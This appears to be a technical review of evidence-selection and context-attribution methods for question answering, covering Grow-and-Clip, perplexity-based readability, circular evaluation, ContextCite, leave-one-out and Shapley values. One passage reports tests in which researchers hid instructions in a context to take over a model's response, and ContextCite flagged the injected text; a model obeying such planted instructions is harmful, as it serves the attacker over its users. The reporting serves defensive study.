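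4. The fourth module forms the evidence forest, a set of small trees that contain the clue words and the answer. This protects the essential words by making them the starting point. At this stage the text resembles the Hastings keyword string, with the right words but few of the connections between them.
5. The fifth module grows the forest into a single tree and then clips branches from it. Growing protects readability by restoring the words that connect the small trees. Clipping protects conciseness by removing what the growth brought in unnecessarily, and the total score guards against cuts that would lose the answer or garble the sentence.

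Using attention weights to rank connections is less ambitious than using them to explain an answer. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiment, deleting the tokens with the most attention barely lowered the model's confidence. High attention to a word is thus poor evidence that the model relied on it, but attention may still be a reasonable guide to which words belong together.

Most of the shortening can happen during growth. The words "duke", "Battle" and "Hastings" are all in the second half of the Hastings sentence, where the verb "led" connects them. If growth stops once the small trees have joined, the 19 words about Sicily never enter the evidence. Clipping then only has to remove details such as "in 1066".

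*Query-focused Sentence Compression in Linear Time* (Handler and O'Connor, 2019) had already used a parse tree to grow short texts for search results. Its method starts with the words the user searched for and considers the other words one at a time, giving priority to those next to a selected word in the tree. A trained classifier accepts or rejects each word until the text reaches a length limit. The method's word choices had an F1 of 0.881 against reference shortenings, compared with 0.852 for a method that optimises the whole sentence at once, and it was about 11 times as fast.

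Handler and O'Connor also describe problems with shortening sentences. Some sentences have no good shortening of the required length. If the text must contain "Kennedy" and fit into 15 characters, "Kennedy kept running" can become only "Kennedy kept" or "Kennedy running". "Aristide fled in 1991" is a good shortening of a longer sentence, but it reads badly when dots mark the missing words ("Aristide...fled...in...1991"). Leaving out the dots makes the text smoother, but readers may take it for an exact quotation.

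### The Super Bowl example

Chen and colleagues demonstrate growing and clipping on a SQuAD sentence about the American football final of the 2015 season. The roots of the trees in the evidence forest have weights of 0.2767, 0.2037 and 0.3230. The tree whose root has the highest weight grows first, and growth continues until the trees join.

The grown text includes the final score of the game. The algorithm then tries removing different branches and calculates the total score of the text left by each cut. The four totals are 0.6439, 0.6572, 0.7006 and 0.6145. The algorithm chooses the cut with the highest total, 0.7006, which removes nodes 22 to 24 of the tree. If punctuation marks count as nodes, these are the "24–10" in the original sentence.

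| Nodes | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The American Football Conference (AFC) champion Denver Broncos | Kept |
| 11 | defeated | Kept |
| 12–21 | the National Football Conference (NFC) champion Carolina Panthers | Kept |
| 22–24 | 24–10 | Clipped |
| 25–31 | to earn their third Super Bowl title | Kept |

The final text is grammatical and keeps the link between the Broncos and the AFC. But the example uses only one clip, which shortens the sentence from 25 words to 24, a very small reduction for an algorithm meant to remove irrelevant words.

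The gain in conciseness is also too small to explain why this cut scored highest. Removing three nodes from a 31-node sentence leaves 28. Even if the second-best cut had removed only one node, the difference in conciseness would be 1/28 − 1/30, or about 0.002, while the two totals differ by 0.0434. Unless conciseness has a very large weight, the difference must come mainly from informativeness or readability.

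Readability is a likely reason the score was removed. A language model can't easily predict the score of a football game from the words before it, so removing the score should lower the perplexity, even though a reader has no trouble understanding "24–10". The formula may therefore have counted the loss of an unpredictable fact as an improvement in readability. That would be harmless here, but many questions ask for facts like dates, doses and prices. Informativeness should protect a number that is the answer, but it gives less protection to one that is only part of the support.

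The example also shows how much irrelevant text may be needed to keep evidence grammatical. In a copy of the passage on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the question is which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. The Panthers are irrelevant to that question, but "defeated" needs an object, and without them the Broncos would have "defeated to earn" a title. The evidence also omits that the game was Super Bowl 50, which is in the previous sentence of the passage. A question-answering model could still pick out the Broncos, so the informativeness score might be perfect even though a careful reader couldn't confirm the answer from the evidence.

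### What the weights and clips decide

Chen and colleagues leave the three weights to be settled by experiment. The choice of weights matters a great deal because the three terms have very different ranges. Informativeness can reach 1, while conciseness is between 0.04 and 0.25 for the four Hastings candidates.

| Candidate | Words | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword string | 8 | 0.125 |
| Short fragment | 4 | 0.25 |
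| Long clause | 25 | 0.04 |
| Trimmed clause | 20 | 0.05 |

The conciseness formula rewards removing a word more when the text is shorter, so it mainly encourages further cuts to text that is already very short. Cutting the long clause from 25 words to 20 raises conciseness by only 0.01. Cutting the keyword string from eight words to four would raise it by 0.125. Removing one word from a 25-word text adds less than 0.002, while removing one from a five-word text adds 0.05, about 30 times as much.

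To illustrate how this affects the choice, suppose the perplexities are 500 for the keyword string, 200 for the fragment, 40 for the long clause and 50 for the trimmed clause. Suppose too that a question-answering model recovers "William the Conqueror" from all four, so each has an informativeness of 1. This is plausible even for the fragment, since a model that has to copy its answer from "William the Conqueror, led" has few other options.

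| Candidate | Readability | Total with all weights at 1 | Total with a readability weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword string | 0.002 | 1.127 | 1.165 |
| Short fragment | 0.005 | **1.255** | 1.350 |
| Long clause | 0.025 | 1.065 | **1.540** |
| Trimmed clause | 0.020 | 1.070 | 1.450 |

The short fragment scores highest with equal weights, and the long clause scores highest when readability has a much larger weight. Chen and colleagues consider the first uninformative and the second too long. They prefer the trimmed clause, which doesn't score highest in either case.

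If the other two weights stay at 1, no readability weight makes the trimmed clause win, because it beats the long clause only when the weight is below 2 and the fragment only when the weight is above 13. Other perplexities could give a different result. For instance, if the cuts didn't raise its perplexity, the trimmed clause would beat the long one at any readability weight. Still, a weighted sum doesn't reliably pick the candidate that best balances the three properties, even when a person can easily see which one that is.

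The number of clips is the other important setting. A single clip can't turn the long clause into the four-word fragment, so a low number helps prevent the algorithm from producing the very short texts that the conciseness formula scores highly. But a fixed number doesn't suit every sentence. One clip may be too many if every phrase in a sentence matters, and it would leave most of the irrelevant words in a sentence with five digressions.

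Clipping also can't produce some shortenings, because it removes whole branches. Handler, Dillon and O'Connor (2019), in *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression*, found that removing whole branches could produce 88.2 percent of the reference shortenings in a standard dataset. The trimmed Hastings clause would be an exception. In an ordinary dependency tree, "duke" and "William" are below "expedition", so cutting the branch that starts at "expedition" would also remove the answer. The restriction would help here, because it would keep the subject of "led".

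### Is perplexity a good test of readability?

The readability formula has a technical complication. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity using the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

Perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier tokens))

Dividing 1 by this number gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to three tokens, their product is 0.001. The cube root of that is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10 and the readability score is 0.1.

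A model that writes text from left to right produces these probabilities as it goes. Question-answering models that copy the answer from a passage estimate only where it starts and ends. Many of them are built on BERT, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. According to Hugging Face's guide, perplexity is "not well defined" for models of this kind. The model that measures informativeness therefore can't also supply the readability score directly.

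One solution is to add a left-to-right model such as GPT-2. Another, from *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019), is to hide each token in turn, record the probability BERT gives it based on all the others, and combine the results into a pseudo-perplexity. A text of 20 tokens then needs 20 separate predictions, which becomes a lot of computation when the algorithm compares many cuts. Salazar and colleagues also trained a model to estimate the combined score in one step.

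Pseudo-perplexity may be the better choice for judging grammar. On a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, it was up to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-2's probabilities. But the two measures aren't interchangeable, and even the same measure can differ between models that split words into tokens differently. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (2023) addresses the related problem of how to score a word such as "souvenir" when BERT splits it into several tokens. If only one token is hidden, the others make it easy to predict. Names often split in the same way, so the choice of method could affect which evidence looks readable. Anyone who changes the language model would also need to choose the readability weight again.

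A language model's probabilities may not match what people find readable. Handler and colleagues took sentences from web news, removed one random branch from each, and asked crowd workers whether the shorter version sounded good. In 64.2 percent of the judgements, the workers said it did not. Removing a complete branch therefore doesn't by itself keep a sentence readable, though Grow-and-Clip should do better than random removal because it chooses its cuts by score.

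The researchers then tried to predict the workers' answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a predictor based only on a language model's probabilities scored 0.583. Adding the grammatical role of the removed branch raised this to 0.646. A fuller set of features reached 0.691, or 0.807 when the predictor was also given the worker's identity, since some people tolerate awkward sentences much more than others. The language model was weak by today's standards, and a current one would probably do better, but grammatical role still added information that this model's probabilities lacked. Workers often accepted removing a time expression, such as "in 1066", but rarely a subject, such as "an expedition".

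These judgements concern only how a sentence sounds. Handler and colleagues told the workers to say yes to a shortening that sounded good even if its meaning had changed. Perplexity has the same limitation, since a sentence like "Take these tablets with alcohol" is fluent. None of the three formulas directly checks whether the evidence still means what the source meant.

Today's language models can attempt the whole task from a written instruction, without a parse tree or a perplexity formula. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) prompts a model to extract the "smallest possible parts" of a text that directly support a claim. The model must avoid whole sentences unless necessary, choose spans that "stand on their own", and copy them character for character. These are nearly the same three requirements that Chen and colleagues scored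 numerically, but the model has to balance them without explicit weights. A program can check that each span is an exact copy, but not that it still makes sense without the surrounding words.

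## What the tests of Grow-and-Clip show

Chen and colleagues asked nine graduate students, working in three groups, to judge whether the shortened texts still made sense. The students rated evidence for questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA on five-point scales. The average scores were above 0.75 on a scale with a maximum of 1, or roughly 4 out of 5. Grow-and-Clip had removed 78.5 percent of the words on SQuAD and 87.2 percent on TriviaQA.

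These are good ratings for texts that a program made by deleting most of a passage. However, Chen and colleagues discarded every item on which raters' agreement was below 0.7. That is reasonable if the disagreement came from careless raters, but people also differ about what is readable. When Handler and colleagues predicted whether crowd workers would accept a shortened sentence, knowing who the worker was improved the predictions considerably. A typical risk of selecting words is producing evidence that some people find readable and others find garbled. The averages probably exclude much of that evidence, and we can't tell how much this raised them, if at all.

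The reductions in length are also less impressive than they sound. Removing 78.5 percent of a typical 155-word SQuAD paragraph leaves about 33 words, and the average sentence in that paragraph has 31. Returning just one of its five sentences would remove about 80 percent. The percentage also depends on the length of the starting text, since adding an irrelevant paragraph would raise it without changing the evidence.

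The raters never compared Grow-and-Clip's output with sentence-level evidence, although a single well-chosen sentence is the obvious comparison. In the sample that Min and colleagues read, one sentence was enough to answer 90 percent of SQuAD questions. Such a sentence might have matched Grow-and-Clip on informativeness and conciseness and beaten it on readability. The ratings support the claim that Grow-and-Clip produces decent evidence, but they don't show that selecting words works better than selecting sentences.

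### Switching off the modules

Chen and colleagues also switched off parts of the algorithm to see what each one contributes.

| Part switched off | Property most relevant to it | Full algorithm | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Conciseness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Growing | Readability | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Clue words | Informativeness | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The conciseness figures appear to be on the raters' scale, since they can't come directly from the algorithm's own formula, which never exceeds 0.5 for a text of two or more words. If so, the result is more convincing, because an algorithm will do well on a score it was built to maximise.

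Each part of Grow-and-Clip works as designed. Leaving out the clue words, which tie the evidence to the question, causes the largest drop, 0.19. These results are the paper's best evidence that there is a trade-off between readability and conciseness and that the algorithm can manage it.

Without clipping, conciseness is still 0.70, so most of the shortening must happen earlier, when the algorithm chooses sentences and decides how far to grow. Without growing, the output should be close to a keyword string, yet its readability is 0.67, above the middle of the scale. Either the raters were lenient or the strings were less garbled than the one in the Hastings example.

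### When the selection already knows the answer

In another test, question-answering models read the evidence in place of the full context. Their accuracy rose when Grow-and-Clip had used the correct answer to distill the evidence. This makes the test circular, so the result doesn't show that models read better without irrelevant words.

When the given answer is correct, Grow-and-Clip's informativeness score is the question-answering model's score on the question. The algorithm searched for text that would lead a model to the correct answer, and in the test, models reading this text gave the correct answer more often.

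A system in use has only its own predicted answer to work from. When Chen and colleagues used predicted answers to distill the evidence, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percent on SQuAD for many of the models, and by more on TriviaQA. Min and colleagues found the same pattern. Their stronger model gained accuracy when it read only the sentence known to contain the answer, but lost accuracy when a selector had to find the sentences.

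Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the evidence is chosen to support the model's first answer. If that answer was wrong, the evidence will usually lead to the same mistake, and accuracy can rise only if the evidence happens to correct it. Accuracy falls when the cuts remove something the model needed. The loss on SQuAD is small, so Grow-and-Clip seems to keep the necessary facts most of the time.

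Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that this circularity can arise in general. A procedure that uses the correct answer to select words can leave out evidence against it, which can make the answer easier to predict from the selection than from the full text. On average, this is impossible without seeing the correct answer. But the proof assumes ideal predictions, and real models can benefit from selection because irrelevant text distracts them, as the misleading sentences about Tadakatsu did.

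Using the predicted answer removes the unfair advantage in accuracy, but the evidence can then make the prediction look more certain than it is. Suppose a model answering the Hastings question gives William a probability of 0.55 and Roger 0.45. A selection that mentions only William might raise his probability to 0.95. The reader would then see strong evidence for an answer that the model had originally scored only slightly above the alternative.

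The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose is to choose evidence that keeps the probabilities of all the answers close to what they were with the full text. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

Divergence = sum over all answers of P(answer, full text) × log [P(answer, full text) ÷ P(answer, evidence)]

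For the selection that mentions only William, the divergence is 0.55 × log(0.55/0.95) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.05), or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A selection that mentions both men and gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 has a divergence of only 0.005. The second selection would be longer and less persuasive, but it would show the reader that the two answers had similar probabilities.

Jethani and colleagues tested these ideas on heart recordings, images of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. On all three, many of the methods that used the correct answer predicted it better from a selection than from the full input. Some of that excess could come from errors in the model that did the scoring, but it was larger than the excess for the methods designed to preserve the probabilities. The remedy itself was less successful on text. On the discharge summaries, the best methods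 that explained only the predicted answer scored −0.614, compared with −0.618 for the best method that preserved the probabilities. (These are average log probabilities, so closer to zero is better.)

A selection can even reveal the answer through a learned code. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this danger about extractors trained together with classifiers. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) studies such selections, which predict the answer better than their visible content should allow.

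Tests designed to catch such selections can miss them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes selections built from a model's predicted labels without using the model further. On film reviews, selections of ten tokens let a separate scoring model reach 83.7 percent accuracy, high enough that the benchmark did not detect them. Grow-and-Clip shows no sign of producing codes like this, and its parse tree and readability score should make them unlikely, but a high score on predicting the answer from the evidence doesn't rule them out.

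### Evidence for wrong answers

The raters scored evidence distilled from predicted answers about the same as evidence distilled from correct ones. This is a success for a tool meant to justify whatever answer it receives, because the quality of its evidence doesn't depend on someone knowing the right answer. A search assistant could attach equally readable evidence to all its answers.

But we can't infer from the equal ratings what the model used to reach its answer. Grow-and-Clip receives the answer as a finished string, so it could return the same evidence for two models that gave the same answer, even if one answered from memory and the other from the passage.

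Equal ratings also seem to conflict with an argument Chen and colleagues make in the method's defence, that bad evidence can still be useful because it can expose a wrong answer. The idea is sensible, because if a system answered "Roger II" to the Hastings question and displayed a fragment about the Kingdom of Sicily, a reader would notice that the fragment doesn't mention Hastings. But this works only if wrong answers tend to get visibly worse evidence than right ones.

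Evidence for wrong answers may well be rated lower than evidence for correct ones, because the overall averages could easily hide the difference. Suppose 85 of 100 predicted answers are correct and their evidence has an average rating of 0.80, while evidence for the 15 wrong answers averages 0.60. The overall average is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.77, only 0.03 below the average for correct answers. A separate average for the wrong answers would test the Einstein argument much better.

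The experiment in which Perez and colleagues assigned an agent to each answer option offers some support for that argument, but also a reason for caution. In DREAM, their test based on dialogues, people who saw no evidence chose a given wrong option 28.4 percent of the time. The figure fell to 24.5 percent when an agent using a simple comparison of word meanings chose a sentence to support that option, so weak evidence may have put some people off. With an agent that queried a much stronger language model, it was 38.7 percent. Evidence is therefore less likely to expose a wrong answer when the selector is better at finding support.

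The agents failed to argue for wrong answers on SQuAD, which is encouraging for Grow-and-Clip. But those agents had to use whole sentences, and a procedure that can delete words can more easily remove text that contradicts its answer.

Deliberately looking for contrary evidence is more reliable. *STEC* (2026), a method for questions that require searching several documents, builds a separate record for each candidate answer. The record contains the evidence for the answer, the evidence that contradicts or weakens it, and a short line of reasoning from the supporting evidence to the answer. The method merges repeated evidence so that duplicates don't make an answer look stronger than it is. For "Roger II", the record could include the statement that William was the duke, which evidence distilled only to support Roger would leave out.

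### Cuts that change the meaning

The Hastings clause that Chen and colleagues prefer omits the expedition, so William himself seems to have "led to" the conquest. That does little harm, but the same cut could be misleading in another text. Suppose a hospital report says "A complaint on behalf of the patient, Ann Lee, led to the closure of the ward", and someone asks for the patient's name. Without "A complaint", the evidence suggests that Ann Lee had the ward closed, when she may not have known about the complaint. A question-answering model would still return her name, so the cut would shorten the evidence without making it less informative.

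Deleting one word can do more damage. Jethani and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a discharge summary containing the phrase "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" means patient. The patient has a 55 percent chance of returning to hospital, but leaving out "denies" makes it look like 80 percent, because "pt chest pain" reads as an ordinary note that the patient has chest pain.

Chen and colleagues describe another of their outputs, for a question about King Solomon, as unreadable. By their definition this is the worse failure, since readability is one of the three properties that evidence should have, but it may be safer in practice. A reader who sees garbled text knows that something is missing and can go back to the source, but a reader who sees a fluent sentence with the wrong subject has no such reason to check.

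Grammatical rules for deletion prevent only some of these errors. *Compressive Summarization with Plausibility and Salience Modeling* (2020) lists phrases that a program can often remove, including prepositional phrases. Removing "at the tennis courts" from "She was at the tennis courts" follows the rule but leaves "She was". Grow-and-Clip's readability score might catch that error, but it would probably accept "pt chest pain" if the language model had been trained on many clinical notes.

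A shortened sentence can match the reference version and still lose the original meaning, because some references contain damaging cuts themselves. *Deleter* (2019) quotes a sentence from Google's collection of shortened sentences in which McDonald's is teaching its employees "to say 'no' to fast food". The reference version is "mcdonalds is teaching to say to fast food", which omits both the employees and the "no". Handler and colleagues used the same collection to measure how many reference shortenings an algorithm could produce by removing whole branches.

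### Later work

No later study appears to have reused Grow-and-Clip or tested it independently, so all its results come from the paper that introduced it. Later research on selecting evidence has used other methods. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that extracting evidence without reasoning first may filter out key clues. Its method, EviOmni, trains a model to reason before it extracts evidence, and hides some tokens during training to avoid leaking information.

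*U3E* (He, Shi and Wu, 2022) compares its selected evidence with evidence that people marked, which the Grow-and-Clip study doesn't do. Its method deletes each sentence in turn, measures how much the model's output for the correct answer changes, and selects the sentences that cause the largest changes as evidence. On C³, a Chinese multiple-choice reading test, He, Shi and Wu used this method only to label the training questions. They then trained a model to predict both the answer and the evidence, and scored it on questions without giving it the answers, which avoids the circularity.

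With the larger of two language models, the predicted evidence scored 76.4 against the human labels, compared with 68.0 when the training labels came from word similarity. Answer accuracy was also slightly higher, at 78.8 percent compared with 77.4 percent without any training on evidence. This kind of check is easier when the selected evidence consists of whole sentences. To test Grow-and-Clip the same way, people would have to mark which words within each sentence are necessary, and a missing "not" would still lower a word-matching score only slightly.

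## The case for measuring what the model depends on

Grow-and-Clip starts from a finished answer. Other researchers look for evidence by testing the model that gave the answer, which is a form of causal attribution. They remove parts of the context, measure how the probability of the answer changes, and select the parts that affect it most.

On this view, the choice between sentences and words is just a setting, because the same procedure can remove pieces of text of any size. But tests so far suggest that the most popular version of the procedure predicts the model's behaviour better when it removes sentences than when it removes words.

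### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest procedure is leave-one-out, which removes each piece of the context in turn and puts it back before removing the next. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a piece as:

Score = log P(answer, full context) − log P(answer, context without the piece)

This score is like comprehensiveness, but uses logarithms. In the earlier Hastings example, deleting the trimmed clause lowered the probability of "William the Conqueror" from 0.90 to 0.30, so the clause's score is log(0.90 ÷ 0.30) = 1.10. Logarithms help with long answers, whose probabilities are tiny because they are the product of their tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.005. Halving that probability changes it by less than 0.003 but changes its logarithm by 0.69, as halving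 any probability does.

The model needs only one forward pass, a single run over the text, to calculate the probability of the answer it already gave, so it doesn't have to write a new answer each time. To explain one statement in a longer response, the procedure keeps the earlier part of the response fixed and measures only that statement's probability.

Leave-one-out needs one pass for the full context and another for each piece. A typical SQuAD paragraph takes 6 passes if the pieces are sentences and 156 if they are words. The Wikipedia articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used from the TyDi QA dataset averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. The procedure also needs the model's probabilities. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that companies that offer models only through an online interface typically don't provide these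 in full.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, needs far fewer passes because it removes many pieces at once. It has five steps:

1. Divide the context into pieces, normally sentences.
2. Create random ablations, which are versions of the context with some pieces removed. Each piece has a one-half chance of being removed, independently of the others.
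3. For each ablation, calculate the probability that the model gives its original answer.
4. Convert each probability p to its logit, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but logits have no limits, which makes them easier to predict by adding up weights.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which pieces remain. The weight of each piece is its score.

The linear model has this form, where each v is 1 if the piece remains and 0 if it doesn't:

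Predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a type of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. The answer depended mainly on two of them, and ContextCite found them with only 32 ablations.

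The number of ablations needed can be smaller than the number of sentences because it grows roughly with k × log(d), where k is the number of pieces that matter and d is the total number. If k stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles the ablations needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much computation as generating the original response, but they can run in parallel, and the same ablations can explain every statement in the response.

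### Two measures of success

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores with two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring pieces. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the scores predict the effects of random ablations. For each ablation, they add up the scores of the remaining pieces. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. It equals 1 when the two orders match perfectly and is around 0 when they are unrelated.

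Suppose that ContextCite gives three sentences, A, B and C, scores of 3, 2 and 0, and that b is −3.

| Sentences remaining | Sum of scores | Predicted probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sums put the second and third rows in the wrong order, so the linear datamodeling score for these four ablations is 0.8. The top-1 drop, which comes from removing A, is log(0.90 ÷ 0.45) = 0.69. Removing B would have caused a larger drop, 0.81. Leave-one-out would have found B because it tries removing each piece on its own, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. But it is less informative about what happens when several pieces are removed together.

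Neither measure checks whether a person would find the evidence readable or convincing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds that the linear datamodeling score is based on probabilities and doesn't directly test whether the answer is still correct.

### Results with sentences

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and a set of news articles to summarise, with up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients (which estimate how much small changes in the input affect the answer) and similarity of meaning. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

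Some of the most useful results come from cases where the evidence doesn't support the answer at all. In tests of ContextCite, researchers hid instructions in the context to take over the model's response. In the largest of these tests, 91 attacks succeeded, and ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of them. A method that looks for supporting text would be unlikely to select such an instruction.

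In another test, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. The researchers had inserted text meant to cause a refusal, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence from the original article about a war protester who set himself on fire. That score was probably correct, since the model also refused without the inserted text.

Causal evidence can also help to identify wrong answers. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. Its replies predicted whether the answer was correct much better than when it checked the answer against the whole context. The agents in Perez and colleagues' experiment searched for sentences that would make a given answer convincing. ContextCite doesn't, so if its evidence fails to support an answer, that is a useful warning. (It is less useful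 for telling whether a fact came from the context or from memory, a task on which Abbas and colleagues found it no better than chance.)

### Results with words

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried ContextCite with single words as the unit, on 1,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. ContextCite again matched or beat the other methods, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than with sentences, which means it predicted the model's behaviour less well.

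The researchers suggest two possible reasons. One is that an answer may depend on many words at once. The number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of pieces that matter, so an answer that depends on 20 words needs about ten times as many ablations as one that depends on two sentences, and more still because a text has more words than sentences.

The other possible reason is that words depend on each other much more strongly than sentences do. Suppose a leaflet says that some tablets are "not safe with alcohol", and a model correctly answers "No" when asked whether they are safe with alcohol. The table gives invented probabilities for that answer when "not", "safe" or both are removed.

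| Text remaining | Probability of "No" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| "not safe with alcohol" | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| "safe with alcohol" | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| "not with alcohol" | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| "with alcohol" | 0.50 | 0.0 |

The word "safe" makes "No" much more likely when "not" is present and much less likely when it isn't. But a linear model has to give "safe" a single weight. In the best fit to these four cases, "not" gets a weight of 3.1, while "safe" gets −0.2 because its two large effects almost cancel out. Someone who selected evidence by these weights would keep "not" and drop the word it negates. Selecting whole sentences avoids this problem.

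A third difficulty is that removing half the words at random leaves text that hardly resembles language, whereas removing half the sentences leaves the remaining ones intact. The seven-word warning "Do not take these tablets with alcohol" survives whole in only one ablation out of 128, so a set of 32 ablations will probably not include it. ContextCite would estimate the importance of each word mostly from fragments such as "not these with alcohol".

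In one DROP example, the question is how many points the teams scored in the third quarter of an American football game, and the model correctly answers zero. The word with the highest score, 14.1, comes from a phrase about "a scoreless third quarter". The word with the second highest, 7.09, comes from a phrase about a scoreless *first* quarter. The first-quarter phrase may have influenced the model, or the linear fit may have failed to separate two similar pieces of text. Removing only that phrase and measuring the answer's probability again would help settle which explanation is right.

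Sentences aren't fully independent either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence removes a fact about Charlie and also makes John the person who visits San Francisco, so the test changes two facts at once.

### How duplicate support hides causes

Leave-one-out can miss evidence completely when two pieces of the context give the same information. Suppose the Hastings context has two sentences that each identify William as the duke, and that the model gives its answer these probabilities:

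| Sentences removed | Probability of the answer | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0 |
| First only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Second only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.50 |

Removing both sentences makes the answer very unlikely, but leave-one-out gives each a score of only 0.02, which suggests that neither matters. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in long documents.

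ContextCite does better in this example because about a quarter of its ablations remove both sentences. A linear fit to the four cases (without LASSO's penalty) gives each sentence a weight of about 1.8, so both would count as evidence. But the fit predicts that the answer would have a probability of 0.36 without either sentence, when the actual figure is 0.20.

The problem gets worse with more copies. If five sentences give the same information, only one ablation in 32 removes all five, on average. In more than a third of cases, a set of 32 ablations would not remove all five even once, and ContextCite would have little evidence that the information matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking how well the scores predict their effects.

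Another solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who achieve something together. It adds the pieces to the context in every possible order and averages how much each piece contributes. In the Hastings example, whichever sentence comes first raises the log-probability by 1.48, and the other adds 0.02. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (1.48 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The two scores add up to 1.50, the effect of removing both sentences.

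Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra piece, so researchers estimate them from samples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sources than one such method, Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing which parts of a context to keep. It recommends leave-one-out only for small computing budgets, because Shapley values were more accurate and robust.

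The same weakness appears outside question answering. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines teams of language models in which every member has an identical clone. Leave-one-out fails there because the clone can do the missing member's work.

Even an accurate method leaves a decision about what to show the reader. Shapley values give equal credit to two equivalent sentences, which fairly describes what the model could rely on. But a reader needs to see only one of them, so a system could measure the influence of both and display one, perhaps with a note that the document repeats the point elsewhere.

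### Making leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT makes leave-one-out practical for large models by combining several shortcuts. It reuses calculations for the text before the removed piece, since these don't change. It can also test the removal of whole paragraphs first, then test only the sentences inside the most important ones.

Suppose a context has 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs. Ordinary leave-one-out runs the model 100 times on 99 sentences, or 9,900 sentences in total. If AttriBoT keeps the best two paragraphs, it runs the model ten times on 90 sentences and then 20 times on 19 sentences, for a total of 1,280, nearly eight times fewer. The shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

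The largest speedup comes from using a smaller model to score the evidence. The large model writes the answer, and a smaller one from the same family estimates how removing each piece would affect that answer's probability. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so explaining a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

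Liu and colleagues used sentences as the unit on SQuAD and HotpotQA, and paragraphs on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They judged AttriBoT mainly by how well it reproduced exact leave-one-out scores, so it shares their failure to detect duplicated evidence. Testing paragraphs first may make this worse. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one has little effect, so AttriBoT could discard both before testing any of their sentences.

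A newer method makes it practical to use single tokens as the unit. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out effects with a number of model evaluations that doesn't depend on the context's length. The method gradually reduces the model's attention to tokens instead of deleting them. It measures how the answer's probability responds to random combinations of small changes, and uses backpropagation, the standard technique for calculating how each input affects an output, to get information about every token at once.

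For a maximum error of about ε, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to:

√log(1/ε) ÷ ε

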